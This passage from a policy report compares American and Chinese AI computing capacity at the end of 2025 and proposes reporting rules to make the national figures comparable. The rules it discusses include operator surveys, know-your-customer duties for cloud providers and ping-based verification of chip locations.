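Huawei's system beats Nvidia's on arithmetic and memory, though Liao acknowledges that it uses far more power. Nvidia's does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per kilowatt. Liao argues that a system Chinese companies can buy is worth more to them than a better one they can't, but doesn't claim that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia.

Good system design is a reason not to dismiss Huawei's chips, but it has a limited effect on the national ratio. A total in H100 equivalents (H100e) already counts all 384 chips in a Huawei system. Better design raises the share of peak performance the chips achieve, which can't exceed 100%. If American chips achieve 40% in training and Chinese chips somehow achieved 100%, an American lead of 7 to 1 would shrink to 2.8 to 1.

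The evidence on what Chinese chips achieve is also ambiguous. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by DeepSeek in which a 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. They interpret this as 60% of the H100's theoretical peak, which would mean the 910C achieved about 80% of its own peak. But in practice H100s reach only 70–75% of their peak on this kind of arithmetic. If DeepSeek compared the measured performance of both chips, the 910C achieved 56–60% of its peak.

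Yew and Wen describe an "electron gap" between the United States and China and argue that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it catch up. China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States, which would almost exactly offset the lower efficiency of Huawei's systems if both countries gave AI the same share of their power. But China also needs enough chips to use that electricity. The argument becomes stronger if Chinese chip production grows and American projects have to wait for power.

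A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case with a later date. The commenter expects China to remain well behind in 2027 because American companies invest four to five times as much and get about twice as much compute for their money, which implies that they add eight to ten times as much compute. The commenter also thinks that after 2030 China might master the most advanced chipmaking equipment just as power shortages slow the United States, but current totals can't test that forecast.

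Efficiency is the strongest challenge to Heim's comparison with employees. If a Chinese model needed half as much computation for the same task, a sevenfold lead in compute would support only 3.5 times as many AI workers. To cancel the lead, Chinese developers would have to be seven times as efficient and stay that far ahead even though American developers could copy any method they published. The six-to-nine-month gap in models shows that Chinese developers get a lot out of limited compute. Some of that performance may come from distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Ahmed reports that a crackdown on distillation is now one of the pressures on Chinese companies.

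The country that owns the chips may not be the only one that benefits from them. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that the infrastructure that gives the United States its advantage also helps Chinese models spread. A data centre in Virginia that runs a Chinese model for an American business is American by location and ownership. The business may well benefit, but the Chinese developer also gains users. Heim counts AI workers by the country that can deploy them, while Bresnick is concerned with whose models do the work, so more accurate chip counts wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

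### Writing the comparison

A sound comparison gives the date, the definition, the unit and the range in one sentence:

At the end of 2025, AI chips in the United States had about 5 to 14 times the peak computing power of those in China, with middle estimates of 7 to 10 times. These figures are measured in H100-equivalents and include estimates of smuggled chips.

Here is an invented bad example, of a kind that is easy to write:

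> America has ten times China's AI computing power, which puts its models and its military years ahead.

It has no date and doesn't specify whether the chips are in the United States, owned by its companies or used by its developers. It takes one number from the top of the middle range, and then draws two conclusions that compute totals can't support. A corrected version would separate the claims:

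By middle estimates, the United States had 7 to 10 times as much installed AI compute as China at the end of 2025. In November 2026, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimated the American lead in AI models at six to nine months. No published figure shows how much AI compute either country's military uses.

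## Reporting rules that would make the figures comparable

Companies that run AI data centres already know most of what outsiders have to estimate, including which chips are installed, where they are and who pays to use them. Largely because no one collects this information under common rules, analysts can only put the American lead in AI compute at the end of 2025 between 5 to 1 and 14 to 1.

### What the OECD asked for

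The OECD's 2023 blueprint was the first guide to help governments assess and plan their national AI compute. It recommends assessing capacity (how much compute a country has and uses), effectiveness (including skills and access) and resilience (security, sovereignty and sustainability). It also calls for wider data collection, measurement standards, and figures that separate AI compute from ordinary computing.

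The blueprint describes several obstacles to comparing countries. "Domestic" compute has no agreed meaning, so each government has to decide whether to include chips that foreign companies own or that are in another country. The same machines can also do both AI and other work. One large cloud company estimated that its business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI, and about 40% of that on ordinary processors. Those shares are surely out of date, but a count of AI chips would still miss any AI work done on other hardware.

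Many organisations had no figures to report. In the OECD's preliminary survey, 27% of respondents said they measured their AI compute, 22% used some metrics but not regularly, 31% didn't measure it, and the rest didn't know.

OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes the main follow-up on measurement, a count of the cloud zones where customers can rent AI chips. The count needs no cooperation from governments, but it doesn't show how many chips a country has.

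### The smallest useful return

A national return is a form that every country would fill in the same way. The OECD's definition of AI compute is too broad for this, because it includes software and devices as small as phones. A workable return would cover AI chips in data centres above a set size. It needs only seven items, and each would close a gap in the current figures:

| Item | Gap it would close |
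|---|---|
| Chip model and count | Nobody can convert China's 52 large facilities, or the 100,000 cards of the Sugon 8000, to H100e with any confidence |
| Precision, dense or sparse | China's June 2026 total could be 2.2 million H100e or as little as 1.5 million |
| Date | Two Chinese agencies' totals are easy to mistake for one series |
| Installed or planned | South Korea's 260,000 chips are future deliveries, while India's 38,000 are already on offer |
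| Location | Company filings rarely show which country the chips are in |
| Owner | China's official totals don't show which companies own the chips |
| Main user | Estimates of what Chinese developers rent abroad run from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e |

The first item is the most valuable because anyone with a list of chip models and counts can calculate a total in FP16, H100e or memory bandwidth, and redo it when the H100 becomes outdated. Reporting the numerical precision would then matter mainly as a check, and for chips whose makers haven't published full specifications.

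Each operator should report the chips that are physically in its buildings, and give the owner and main user as labels. Every chip would then appear once, however many companies have it in their accounts. Here is an invented set of three returns:

| Location | Chips | H100e | Owner based in | Main user based in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20,000 B200s | 50,000 | United States | United States |
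| Malaysia | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | United States | China |
| China | 60,000 Ascend 910Cs | 46,200 | China | China |

The United States has 50,000 H100e by location, and China has 46,200. Counting by ownership raises the American figure to 60,000. Counting by use puts China ahead, with 56,200 against 50,000. Readers can make all three comparisons from the same three rows, without combining figures from different publishers.

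"Main user" is the weakest item. It works for a cluster rented to one developer, but a cloud site with thousands of customers has no main user. Its operator could instead report the share of chip-hours used by customers from each country.

### A survey of operators

The simplest way to collect the returns is a compulsory survey run by a statistics agency. A voluntary survey would miss the owners with the most to hide.

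China and the United States could both build on current or proposed data collection. China's National Data Administration already monitors more than 1,100 facilities. The US energy survey proposed for 2027 could cover chips as well as electricity, if the agency has the authority to collect that information.

A survey could supply all seven items for the chips that operators admit to having, but an operator who bought smuggled chips might leave them out. Operators may also know only their direct customer, which could be a reseller.

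Reporting should cost little compared with the chips themselves. As an illustration, if 500 operators each spent 40 hours a year on the form, the total would be 20,000 hours, or about ten full-time jobs. A company that has spent billions of dollars on hardware will have an inventory. The largest cloud companies and AI developers are likely to object because they treat their chip counts as trade secrets.

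### Know-your-customer duties

A know-your-customer rule like the one for banks would require cloud providers to identify whoever rents a large number of chips and trace who owns that company. This is the most direct way to measure remote access. If providers' records showed exactly how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, the width of ChinaTalk's range for all the compute available to them would shrink from 3.0 million H100e to about 1.8 million.

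The American rule of November 2026 creates part of such a duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires data centres and chip exporters to check whether their customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners. Exporters must also report shipments that are exempt from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries because the buyer is American. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). If the reports include chip counts, BIS could publish totals for each country without naming any company.

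The rule would leave large gaps in the statistics. It exempts commercial recommender systems, and it covers data centres abroad, so it wouldn't reveal what Chinese companies rent inside the United States. Morrison Foerster explains that its threshold of about 760 H100s applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators, 14,000 in total, without any operator passing the threshold.

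The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would add less. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These reports may help investigators, but they can't be added up into a total, because most rentals aren't suspicious and wouldn't be reported.

The host country may know even less than the cloud provider. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in December 2026 that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers in the country. Malaysia asked the United States for the importers' names. Malaysia could answer much of this question by surveying operators.

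Providers already bill customers for the chips they use, so most of the extra cost would come from tracing owners through shell companies and resellers. Cloud companies have a reason to object, since customers could move to a provider that asks fewer questions. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The comment period closes on 19 January 2027, so both could still change.

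### Chip location verification

Location verification means checking where a chip is after its sale. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, reviewed five kinds in 2026: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that a method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification, a form of geolocation, met all four criteria.

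In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a Singaporean server, so it couldn't pass for one in Johor. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the check is better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at finding a missing one. A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, but it may also be broken or switched off.

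The method would reveal much less about national totals than a survey would. It measures only a chip's location, so it can't show who owns or uses the chip. It also wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States or Chinese-designed chips, which supply about half of the compute inside China. It would mainly help narrow the smuggling estimate, where the high figure is about seven times the low one. Even that would take years, because many of the smuggled chips are already in China.

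A registry would make the checks more useful. CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. BIS could then list where each chip should be and use the pings to test that list.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that setting up a software-only system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. The final cost could be well above the IAPS estimate, though. According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), CSET judged software signing the cheapest option but also the least secure, and recommended putting the feature in firmware, the built-in code that controls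 the chip. The network would need between 39 and 500 servers around the world.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification for exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). By 8 December the House had included the Act in its annual defence bill, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

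The committee's text doesn't guarantee useful data. The department could choose pings, but it could also accept periodic audits or, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports, company statements. Rehman points out that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive. A company statement would be little better than a survey answer.

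The chip industry opposes the tracking mandates partly on feasibility grounds. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America notes that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

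The security objection is harder to dismiss. Nvidia has campaigned against "kill switches" in its chips, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill can't be read as requiring one. R Street objects instead that pings would open a network path into the part of the chip that protects customers' data, and that the servers would also become a target. A ban on kill switches doesn't address that risk, which would have to be tested before the feature went into millions of chips.

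### The case for keeping the figures secret

Competitors could use a company's chip count to judge how large a model it will train next, and suppliers could use it to judge how badly the company needs more hardware. Investors already get some of this information from filings, but not site by site or chip by chip.

A full list of sites would also help anyone planning sabotage, espionage or theft. Outsiders can already find the largest sites in satellite images, so the main danger is revealing smaller sites and exactly what each site contains.

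Governments also worry that reporting would help a rival. China has good reason to worry, since a list of its chips by owner would help American officials enforce export controls. An American list could show Chinese planners which sites matter most. If one country reported honestly while the other hid part of its stock, the honest one would give up information and get a misleading comparison in return.

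These are good arguments against publishing the returns themselves, but much weaker ones against publishing a national total. But even a total can reveal a company's capacity. If a country has two operators with 60,000 and 40,000 H100e, each can subtract its own capacity from a published total of 100,000 to find the other's. Statistics agencies usually withhold figures that one or two companies dominate. Publishing a range, such as 50,000 to 150,000, would also work.

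Publishing the totals after a delay would protect countries' plans with little effect on the comparison. If a country's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, its stock is about 1.6 times as large six months later, so an old total is a poor guide to the current one. The ratio between two countries is still correct for the date of the returns, provided both use the same date.

Governments that fear helping a rival could send their returns in confidence to a neutral body, which would convert them all by one method and publish only the totals. That body could also check the returns against chip sales. If chip designers had sold 20 million H100e and all the countries together reported 17 million, about 3 million would be retired, uninstalled or undeclared. The check wouldn't show which country was hiding any undeclared chips, and it would be weakest for the chips that China makes for itself. Rival governments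 would therefore need some inspections before relying on the returns for an agreement to limit compute.

### Who has taken this up

There are no publicly known negotiations between the US and China, or at the UN or OECD, on a common reporting form for AI compute. The US and China could discuss one privately in the AI dialogue they announced in 2026, but neither has announced a commitment to exchange figures.

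UN discussions have concentrated on access to compute. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, records proposals for global funds to pay for compute, regional training hubs and shared infrastructure. The managers of such a fund would need to know which countries were short of compute, so they might eventually want countries to report how much they have. The OECD is the furthest along on measurement, but China isn't a member, so reporting through the OECD would leave out half of the comparison that most people want.

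Some improvements need no negotiation. For example, China's ministry could label its quarterly total "FP16, dense" or "FP16, sparse", which would make clear whether the total uses sparse ratings without revealing anything about any site or company.
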